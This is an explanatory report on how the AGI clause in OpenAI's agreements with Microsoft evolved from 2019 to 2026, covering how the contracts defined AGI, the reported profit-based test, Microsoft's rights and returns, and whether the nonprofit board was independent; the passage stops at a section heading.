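# The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

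## What did OpenAI and Microsoft agree to, and why did AGI come into it?

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the agreements between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, for years its largest investor. It let Microsoft use and sell OpenAI's technology, but only up to the point of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that does most paid work better than people do. The clause dates from 2019, when Microsoft first invested, and appears to have ended in April 2026, when the companies amended their agreement. OpenAI presented it as a way to protect its nonprofit mission by keeping the most powerful technology out of Microsoft's hands, however much Microsoft invested. Its history bears on whether a term in a commercial contract can constrain an AI developer and the investor funding it.

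### The nonprofit and its Charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Wealthy backers committed at least $1 billion, according to *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019). The founders thought about who would own AGI from the start. Musk worried that a single company might come to own the intellectual property behind it, according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019).

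OpenAI had to rent computing power from cloud providers, companies that sell time on their data centres. The first was Amazon, which provided $50 million of computing in return for a $10 million commitment. In 2016 OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, after Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing over three years. A year later OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive replied that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and Google took the job instead. These details come from GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit mission. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his claims, so they give only a partial record.

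Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified at the trial in May 2026 that the Dota 2 work convinced the founders they would "need a big computer". They discussed adopting a for-profit structure. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026), Musk did not object but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interest, and he left the board in early 2018 when the founders could not agree.

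That April, OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. It states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chess program fails this definition because it outperforms people at only one task. A system that needs a person to steer it through every job also fails, because it is not highly autonomous. OpenAI included no test, list of occupations or method of measurement, which is normal for a mission statement. But as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete.

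OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put first the interests of someone whose affairs you manage), and promised to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It expected to need "substantial resources", and said it would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The tension between OpenAI's mission and its need for money was therefore present in the Charter more than a year before Microsoft invested.

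### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a hybrid company that sat beneath the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers in the following years, and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve the mission. A nonprofit cannot sell shares or promise investors a return. An ordinary company can, but its owners expect it to earn as much as possible.

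OpenAI called the hybrid a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a preset limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

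The nonprofit's board controlled the company. In March 2019, three of its eight directors were OpenAI employees: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Every investor signed an agreement accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if the investor lost its entire stake.

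In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI's position, as Kahn reported it, was that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity at large. Both can be right, because a cap that high would have no effect on even a very successful company unless it created something on the order of AGI.

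### The July 2019 deal

OpenAI (2019) announced on July 22, 2019 that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, that the two would develop supercomputers on Azure, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, explained that increasingly powerful AI takes a lot of capital for computing. The most obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI therefore intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market.

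Licensing let OpenAI, which had about 100 employees that spring, continue its research while Microsoft handled sales. The term "pre-AGI" limited the licensing to what OpenAI made on the way to AGI. OpenAI's stated purpose was to build AGI for everyone's benefit, so it could hardly sell AGI itself to one of the world's largest companies to fund its development. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would not license even pre-AGI technology if doing so conflicted with its mission. The announcement describes AGI as a system that masters fields of study at the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human, whereas the Charter defines AGI in terms of paid work.

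Microsoft's reasons were commercial. In June 2019, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training AI models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising and went ahead with the investment. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return on the investment.

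Much of Microsoft's investment was always going to return to Microsoft. Brockman described the $1 billion as a cash investment, and Altman said that most of it would be spent on computing power (SiliconANGLE, 2019), of which Microsoft would eventually become the only supplier. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found the same pattern in a study of three partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. It calls this "circular spending" and notes that it can reduce the investor's potential loss.

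### Licence, exclusivity and revenue share

Three commercial terms recur in every version of the agreement. The first is a licence, which is permission to use something another party owns. OpenAI kept ownership of its models, and Microsoft got the right to build them into products and sell access to them.

Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises to license nobody else. In the 2019 announcement, Microsoft was only OpenAI's "preferred partner". In 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. At the 2026 trial, Nadella described the licence that came out of the three investments as exclusive, except that OpenAI could still sell its own technology. Customers could therefore buy the technology from OpenAI or Microsoft, but not from rival clouds such as Amazon's. OpenAI had also agreed to buy cloud services only from Microsoft.

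A revenue share is a percentage of sales that one company pays to another, whether or not it makes a profit. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of the revenue covered by their arrangement, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

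### The three investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, with an option to invest a second billion, then up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The FTC's staff put the total at $13.75 billion, including $750 million that Microsoft reportedly added in October 2024. OpenAI also got custom-built supercomputers and cloud services. In return, Microsoft got the licence, OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of OpenAI's revenue and a capped return on its investment.

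Microsoft also got influence over the company. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it effectively had a veto, even though it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

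The 2021 deal closed in March, but the companies did not disclose it until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of proposed terms, and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the goal that people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president there. She testified that Altman had called the target important for securing continued investment from Microsoft. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and added a paid subscription in February 2023. By then it had become the product business that Brockman had said it wanted to avoid becoming, but the contract still distinguished pre-AGI technology from AGI.

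Microsoft had more at stake in that line after its $10 billion investment in January 2023. Nadella testified that the company could not afford a second supercomputer for itself in addition to the one it built for OpenAI, so its own AI researchers had less computing power. According to GeekWire, he also testified that Microsoft was leaving much of the development of core intellectual property (IP) to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion, or about seven times as much. A footnote provided for an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025, which compounds to slightly more than double in four years. Nadella confirmed the figures and added that the return could as easily have been zero.

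### The clause and its versions

Before October 2025, the AGI clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and its other commercial terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached.

OpenAI described the arrangement this way on its website in 2023, in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Nadella gave the same account in his testimony, saying that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. Accounts differ on how far the exclusion reached. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the existing licences themselves end once the board declares that AGI has been reached, so Microsoft would lose the older models as well as the new one.

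The cap limited how much money Microsoft could take out of OpenAI, and the AGI clause limited which OpenAI technology Microsoft could have rights to.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI and Microsoft kept rights to models made after AGI. The same restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and left it with a stake of roughly 27 percent. The definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed by February 27, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment under which OpenAI's revenue share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Ars Technica both take the phrase to refer to the clause. Willison concludes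 that the clause is dead, "as far as I can tell".

| Version | Main commercial terms | The AGI clause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion; licence to pre-AGI technology; Microsoft to be exclusive cloud provider | Begins: no rights for Microsoft after AGI |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | In force |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | In force; The Information, quoted by Willison, later reported an added test tied to about $100 billion in profits |
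| October 2025 | Stake of roughly 27 percent; rights to models and products through 2032; revenue share until the panel verifies AGI | Weakened: an expert panel must verify a declaration, and Microsoft's rights include models made after AGI |
| April 2026 | Licence through 2032, now non-exclusive; OpenAI's revenue share through 2030, with a cap on the total; Microsoft pays no revenue share | Appears to have ended |

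## What did the contracts say AGI was, and who decided?

For almost seven years, people outside the two companies knew the AGI clause only from OpenAI's descriptions of it and from press reports. In May 2026, the 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. In the 36-page agreement, the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

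The evidence for the later agreements is less direct. It consists of a judge's summary of the deals, Satya Nadella's testimony, OpenAI's public statements and press reports, one of which is based on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to all of these sources, OpenAI's board would declare AGI, but their accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost after a declaration and how a profit test added in 2023 related to the original definition.

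### The definition

The contract uses the Charter's definition with one small change. The Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", while the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system". Suppose OpenAI had one model that wrote software better than programmers, another that did legal work better than lawyers, and so on through most occupations, but no single model that could do it all. Together these models would meet the Charter's definition, but none would meet the contract's on its own. The change may make no difference, since many contracts include a standard clause under which the singular covers the plural. Even so, the companies would have had to agree on what counted as one system before they could apply the definition to a product built from several models.

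Accounts of the clause often replace the definition with something looser. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes the trigger as the point at which AI "could outsmart humans". The world-expert standard in OpenAI's 2019 announcement differs from both. A model that beat every professor at every exam would meet the news outlet's description and the 2019 standard, but it would not be AGI under the contract if a person still had to set up each task and check each result. A system could also meet the contract's definition without mastering any field of study, because most paid work does not require a world expert.

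The trial made the wording public but did not test it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI, because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. On the day of closing arguments, The Information reported that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but had "eluded direct discussion".

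### A licence to one model for one year

Gonzalez Rogers set out the terms of all three deals in January 2026, in a ruling that sent most of Musk's claims to trial. The text is on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She treated its facts as undisputed except where she noted otherwise, so it is firmer evidence than the exhibits either side chose to emphasise.

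Microsoft made two agreements in July 2019. Under the investment agreement, it put $1 billion into OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, in return for a stake and a right to profits of up to $20 billion. Under the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, signed with both OpenAI LP and the nonprofit, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and be the only supplier of cloud computing to both organisations. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year. During that year OpenAI could not make the model open source, which would have let anyone download and adapt it.

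This was far less than the licence Microsoft later held. The judge did not name the model, but the GPT-3 licence of 2020 would fit her description. Altman explained that licence to Musk in an October 2020 text message, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, but that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself and would keep offering other customers access to the model.

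Microsoft gave up very little by accepting the AGI exclusion in 2019, because its licence covered only one model for one year. The licence would have covered AGI only if OpenAI had built it almost at once and then chosen that system as the one to license. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The narrow licence gave them a second reason not to worry. The exclusion became a serious matter for Microsoft only as later agreements widened its rights.

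### Who made the declaration

OpenAI said on its website's structure page that its board would make the decision. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the board's authority as "sole", and The Information also reported that the decision was the board's.

The board ran the nonprofit, which had signed the collaboration agreement, so one party to the contract would decide whether the other party's rights had ended. Other contracts also give one party this kind of power. A publisher, for example, usually decides whether an author's manuscript is acceptable and can withhold payment if it is not. Courts generally expect whoever holds such a power to use it in good faith, so Microsoft could have challenged a declaration that the directors did not honestly believe. It would have had a much harder case against directors who did believe it and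 had some evidence, and the definition was so loose that honest directors could have reached either conclusion.

No outside body seems to have had a role before October 2025. When OpenAI announced its new agreement that month, it listed verification by an expert panel under "What has evolved" and wrote that a declaration of AGI "will now be verified". Until then, if Microsoft had disagreed with the board, the companies would have had to negotiate or go to whatever court or arbitrator the contract provided for.

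Microsoft could probably influence what kind of company OpenAI was, but could not stop its board from declaring AGI under the original definition. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft obtained the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology, and few decisions would have affected that more than a declaration of AGI. But the known examples, from OpenAI's internal memo of June 2019, are of a different kind, such as mergers and changes to the company's structure. A Microsoft veto would also contradict the reports that the board alone could declare AGI.

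### What a declaration would have cost Microsoft

Suppose the October 2025 agreement had never happened and OpenAI's board had declared a new model to be AGI in January 2028. Microsoft would have been selling products, such as its assistant Copilot, built on older OpenAI models. Later that year, OpenAI might have released a small, cheap model that fell well short of AGI. Which of these models Microsoft could use would have depended on what the exclusion covered, and the public accounts support three different answers.

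| What the clause excluded | Older models already in Microsoft's products | A small model released after the declaration | The AGI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only systems that are themselves AGI | Microsoft keeps them | Microsoft can use it | No rights |
| Everything OpenAI makes after the declaration | Microsoft keeps them | No rights | No rights |
| All of OpenAI's technology | Microsoft loses them | No rights | No rights |

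OpenAI's structure page supports the view that only AGI itself fell outside the deal. The company wrote there that AGI is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms", which on its face does not affect Microsoft's rights to everything else. The 2019 announcement is less clear, because OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies", which could mean either technology less capable than AGI or technology that OpenAI made before AGI arrived.

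Other statements point to a cut-off date. Nadella testified that under the initial agreements Microsoft got no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft could continue using existing models but risked losing "any future versions developed beyond that point". OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights now included "models post-AGI", which implies that they had not before. Under a cut-off date, Microsoft would have had no rights even to the small cheap model.

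The idea that Microsoft would have lost everything comes from press and outside commentary. Willison describes Microsoft's commercial rights as becoming "null and void" once OpenAI achieved AGI, and The Information wrote that OpenAI could "cut off access". TechRepublic has published two different accounts. The existing licences end with the declaration of AGI in its article on OpenAI's corporate structure, but Microsoft keeps the existing models in its article on the new agreement. The companies' own statements don't go as far as a complete loss, and each is about AGI or what OpenAI would make after it.

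Microsoft would probably still have lost its exclusivity on the older models. In October 2025 OpenAI listed the "key elements" that the new agreement preserved, including Microsoft's exclusive IP rights and "Azure API exclusivity until Artificial General Intelligence". An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model, and exclusivity meant those companies had to connect through Microsoft's cloud. If the new agreement preserved these terms, exclusivity under the earlier one also ran only until AGI. After that, Microsoft could have kept running Copilot on an older model, but Amazon or Google would have been free to sell the same model.

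The words "other commercial terms" could include the revenue share. If they did, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft nothing on its sales of AGI.

Before October 2025, a declaration of AGI would most likely have left Microsoft with the models it already had, but without exclusivity or any claim on AGI. The evidence also leans towards a cut-off date for later models, though the structure page does not settle this. Copilot would have worked as before at first, then gradually fallen behind as OpenAI and its other customers moved to better models.

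Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, according to The Information, and only a declaration of AGI threatened that access before then. Microsoft would have lost three years of rights to new models if the declaration had come in January 2028, but only one year if it had come in January 2030. Unless the companies extended the licence, Microsoft would have lost less the later the declaration came, which was a weakness in a safeguard meant for a technology that might arrive late.

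### What the 2021 and 2023 agreements added

In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, on which it could receive up to $12 billion. The companies also amended the collaboration agreement. Microsoft would build more supercomputing capacity, and it gained wider rights to commercialise what OpenAI developed with it. In January 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion, and a further amendment expanded its rights to OpenAI's IP again. Returns on that investment were initially capped at $60 billion, and the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025.

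The ceiling on what Microsoft could take out fell from 20 times its investment in 2019 to six times in 2021 and 2023, in line with OpenAI's promise of lower multiples in later rounds. But OpenAI was selling much larger stakes, so the ceiling in dollars rose from $20 billion to $92 billion.

Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Besides the exclusive licence, Microsoft received what he called "know-how", meaning knowledge of how OpenAI built its models as well as the models themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft had the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and could later place one for every ten OpenAI employees.

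According to GeekWire, Nadella wrote in an internal email in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its early personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to have the IP from the partnership and also to build its own knowledge and capabilities.

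This created a problem for the AGI clause, because excluding AGI from the licence would have achieved little if Microsoft could have used its knowledge of how OpenAI built earlier models to build AGI itself. According to TechRepublic, the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own with OpenAI's research, which left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's pace and definitions.

As TechRepublic describes it, the bar covered only OpenAI's research, so Microsoft could presumably have pursued AGI with methods it had developed independently. But Microsoft would have had trouble showing that a method was independent, because its employees worked inside OpenAI and its own researchers had learned from OpenAI's models for years. Applying the bar also required a definition of AGI before any AGI existed. A laboratory does not always know in advance what a larger model will be able to do, so Microsoft's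 lawyers would have had to judge whether a project was an attempt at AGI or just a better version of Copilot.

### Sufficient AGI

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that the 2023 agreement contained another test of AGI, which became known as "sufficient AGI". In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That amount was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

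This is The Information's paraphrase of investor documents about a contract, so the wording may differ from the contract's. If it is close, the important word is "ability". Under the reported wording, OpenAI needed systems that could earn the money, even if they had not yet earned it, so the finding would have rested on a forecast. OpenAI could have met the test with a model it had just finished training and had not yet sold to anyone. Press accounts often leave this out and say that AGI means $100 billion in profit.

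A forecast of total profit also needs a period, and the reported wording gives none. If 25 years was acceptable, a product making $4 billion a year would have reached $100 billion, and a fairly ordinary software business could have qualified as AGI. If the limit was five years, OpenAI would have needed $20 billion a year. The forecast would depend as heavily on assumptions about competitors' prices and the cost of computing. OpenAI's 2022 goal of $100 million in revenue, before costs, was a thousandth of the reported profit threshold.

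Microsoft could have contested a profit forecast more easily than a judgement about whether a machine outperformed humans. It received a share of OpenAI's revenue and sold OpenAI the computing that made up much of its costs, so it could have checked many of the numbers itself.

Accounts differ on how the profit test related to the board's original power. The wording "only when" makes the profit level a requirement, so OpenAI could not have reached AGI without it, whatever its board thought. TechRepublic instead reports that Microsoft risked losing access to future versions once OpenAI declared AGI "or the technology reached a set profitability threshold". With "or", the profit level was an additional way to trigger the clause and did not restrict the board. If the test was a requirement, the 2023 change protected Microsoft against an early declaration, but if it was an alternative, the change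 gave Microsoft one more way to lose its rights.

It is easier to see why Microsoft would have wanted a requirement, since it was about to invest ten times its initial investment. The size of the threshold also suggests a requirement. It was the sum that would pay the earliest investors in full, so OpenAI could not have withheld AGI from Microsoft until it had technology capable of earning Microsoft's whole return. Only The Information's account is tied to particular documents. None of this is conclusive, and TechRepublic may have been describing a separate provision.

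Microsoft's right to profit was separate from its licence. It held that right under the investment agreements, and OpenAI's structure page excludes AGI from licences and commercial terms, but not from investors' returns. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence. In his scenario, the investors complained after the board "cut them a check for their capped return and said 'bye'", although they had received everything they agreed to.

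### From $92 billion to $100 billion

The January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire attributes to the company's president, Brad Smith, put the return at $92 billion. The court order lists ceilings of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion on the three investments, which add up to that figure. The $92 billion was therefore the most that Microsoft could receive under the contracts, not an estimate of what OpenAI would earn, although reports of the trial described the memo as projecting a return.

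The two sources differ on what the 20 percent annual increase applied to. FindLaw's text of the order applies it only to the $60 billion from the 2023 investment. The $32 billion from the earlier deals would then have stayed the same, and the total would have grown by 70 percent after four increases. GeekWire reports that the total would double within four years, which would be right if the increase applied to the whole $92 billion. The order is more precise, since the judge described each investment separately. The table shows both versions in billions of dollars and assumes that the first increase took effect in January 2025.

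| From January | Ceiling on the 2023 investment | Microsoft's total if only that ceiling rises | Microsoft's total if the whole $92 billion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 2025 | 72.0 | 104.0 | 110.4 |
| 2026 | 86.4 | 118.4 | 132.5 |
| 2027 | 103.7 | 135.7 | 159.0 |
| 2028 | 124.4 | 156.4 | 190.8 |

In 2023, Microsoft accounted for about $92 billion of the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI could owe its earliest investors, leaving about $8 billion for the rest of the group. At the first-round limit of 100 times the investment, $8 billion would correspond to investments of $80 million. The $100 billion is rounded, so the true remainder could be several billion higher or lower, but the figures are consistent. The test closely followed Microsoft's interests, because most of the threshold described as what the earliest investors could earn was Microsoft's share.

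The match ended in January 2025, a month after The Information's report, when Microsoft's own ceiling passed $100 billion. If the contract named a fixed sum, OpenAI could from then on have reached sufficient AGI with systems that could not earn enough to pay even Microsoft in full. If the contract instead referred to whatever the earliest investors could claim at the time, the threshold would have risen with the ceiling, and a system that counted as AGI one year might not have counted the next. In January 2026, OpenAI would have needed systems that could earn at least $118.4 billion, and two years later, at least $156.4 billion.

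With the AGI threshold rising each year, it would also have mattered a good deal whether OpenAI had to earn the money or only show that it could. The threshold was due to rise by $14.4 billion in January 2026 and by $17.3 billion in January 2027. If OpenAI had to earn the money and made $10 billion a year, it would have been further from the threshold each January than it had been the year before.

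Only the first of these increases can have taken effect. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the ceiling on Microsoft's returns, so the reported test no longer had an obvious amount to refer to.

OpenAI's representative testified that the total cap for OpenAI LP was "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to receive this amount before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Comparing this with the $100 billion profit test is rough, because the cap dates from the 2019 structure and the test from the 2023 agreement. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have met the test, and Microsoft could have lost its claim on later technology, when investors still had to receive more than $150 billion before the nonprofit got any of the surplus.

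### When the two tests disagree

The original definition depends on what a system can do, whereas the profit test measures how much its owner can earn from it. A system that meets one will often meet the other, but two examples show how it can meet only one.

OpenAI could build AGI under the 2019 definition and still have no prospect of $100 billion in profit. If it built a system that did most paid work better than people, and several competitors built equally good ones within months, customers could switch between them and prices would fall until they barely covered the cost of computing. OpenAI could also reach $100 billion without building such a system. If it turned ChatGPT into a search and advertising business that made $10 billion a year in profit, it would get there in ten years, even if ChatGPT still could not do most people's jobs.

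Whether either of these would have triggered the clause depends on how the companies combined the tests. The Information's phrase "only when" could mean that the profit test replaced the original definition or that OpenAI had to satisfy both. TechRepublic's "or" fits a contract in which satisfying either test was enough.

| How the contract combined the tests | Does most paid work, earns little profit | Earns $100 billion, cannot do most paid work |
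|---|---|---|
| The 2019 definition alone | AGI | Not AGI |
| The profit test alone | Not AGI | AGI |
| Both required | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Either one enough | AGI | AGI |

OpenAI's Charter is about a system that does most paid work. If the profit level was a requirement, Microsoft would have kept its licence to such a system for as long as competition held down OpenAI's earnings, even though the exclusion existed to prevent that. If reaching the profit level was enough by itself, profits from the advertising business would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later models without anyone having built AGI in the Charter's sense.

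In 2018, Altman treated building AGI and building a valuable product as alternative outcomes. That August, he sent Musk the proposed terms for the capped-profit company and wrote that he did not expect to take any equity. He added that he might want some if it turned out that OpenAI was not going to build AGI but was "going to build something valuable", according to the email in The Verge's list of exhibits. Under the profit test that The Information reported in December 2024, however, a product would count as AGI if it was valuable enough.

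Profit also depends on factors unrelated to the system, including the contract itself. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of the revenue their arrangement covered. Suppose that it covered all of OpenAI's revenue, that computing, staff and other costs took 70 cents of every dollar, and that the contract counted profit after the payment to Microsoft. OpenAI would then keep 10 cents of every dollar and need $1 trillion in sales to generate $100 billion in profit. Without the revenue share, it would keep 30 cents and need about $333 billion. On these assumptions, the payments to Microsoft would have tripled the sales OpenAI needed before its technology counted as AGI.

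## How was the clause meant to protect OpenAI's mission, and could it?

OpenAI needed billions of dollars to build AGI, and anyone who could supply that much would want something in return. The AGI clause let OpenAI offer Microsoft the weaker systems it built along the way, spend the money on building AGI, and keep AGI under a nonprofit board that had no duty to make money for investors.

### The argument for the clause

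Before OpenAI existed, Altman already wanted to separate ownership of the technology from the rewards for building it. In 2015 he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, quotes the proposal. The 2019 deal extended the idea to an investor, since Microsoft could make money from OpenAI's work but would not get AGI.

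Five months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, Altman (2023) argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI's structure protected its mission. He wrote that the nonprofit fully controlled the commercial company, that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that each director had a fiduciary duty to the mission. He added that most directors were independent and held no equity, that Microsoft had no board seat, and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

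The clause was a serious attempt to let OpenAI raise money without giving its investors AGI. A developer without money has little influence over how AGI turns out, because someone richer will build it first. But a developer that takes ordinary investment ends up owing AGI, or the profits from it, to its shareholders. OpenAI therefore got Microsoft to give up AGI in advance, when AGI seemed remote and giving it up was a small concession, so that OpenAI would not have to rely on Microsoft's goodwill later. The directors responsible for deciding whether AGI had been reached would gain nothing personally by keeping Microsoft happy.

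For the clause to protect the mission, however, five things had to be true:

- The board was independent of Microsoft.
- The directors knew what OpenAI had built.
- They were willing to declare AGI, even if it put the company at risk.
- A declaration took something from Microsoft that mattered.
- Ending Microsoft's rights made AGI safer or spread its benefits more widely.

### Was the board independent of Microsoft?

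Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which draws on the contracts and internal documents, shows that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used the right, and the companies left it out of the 2023 agreement. Altman was correct that Microsoft had no seat, but for the first three and a half years Microsoft could have chosen to take one.

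British merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy (for instance by vetoing proposals), from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA concluded that this influence was at a "high level" but fell short of control. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing, so its finding is weaker evidence about earlier years.

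OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the regulator that Microsoft had no influence or control over it. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. The published decision omits the details because they are commercially confidential. OpenAI had renegotiated its computing arrangements with Microsoft by the time the investigation ended, so it may have had its own reasons to emphasise its dependence.

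The difference between influence and control settled the merger case, but it matters less for the AGI clause. OpenAI's directors might have put off declaring AGI if they feared losing computing power or the next investment, even if Microsoft had no power to forbid a declaration.

Microsoft also had approval rights over major decisions. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. But he also testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, according to GeekWire. The nonprofit therefore needed Microsoft's consent to change the structure meant to keep it independent of investors.

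Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of its rival Anthropic, objected to these rights as the 2019 deal was closing. His main safety demand was to preserve a "merge and assist" commitment, under which OpenAI would stop competing if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, and would put its resources behind that developer. According to a New Yorker passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed, but in June Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting attributes the account of Amodei's demand to his notes.

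Amodei later left to run a competitor, so his notes are not a neutral source, but they are consistent with the approval rights in OpenAI's internal memo from the same month. In March 2019 OpenAI had publicly said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. The deal that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence also gave Microsoft the power to block such a merger. OpenAI could perhaps have helped a rival without merging, though a merger would have been the most complete form of help.

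### Did the directors know what OpenAI had built?

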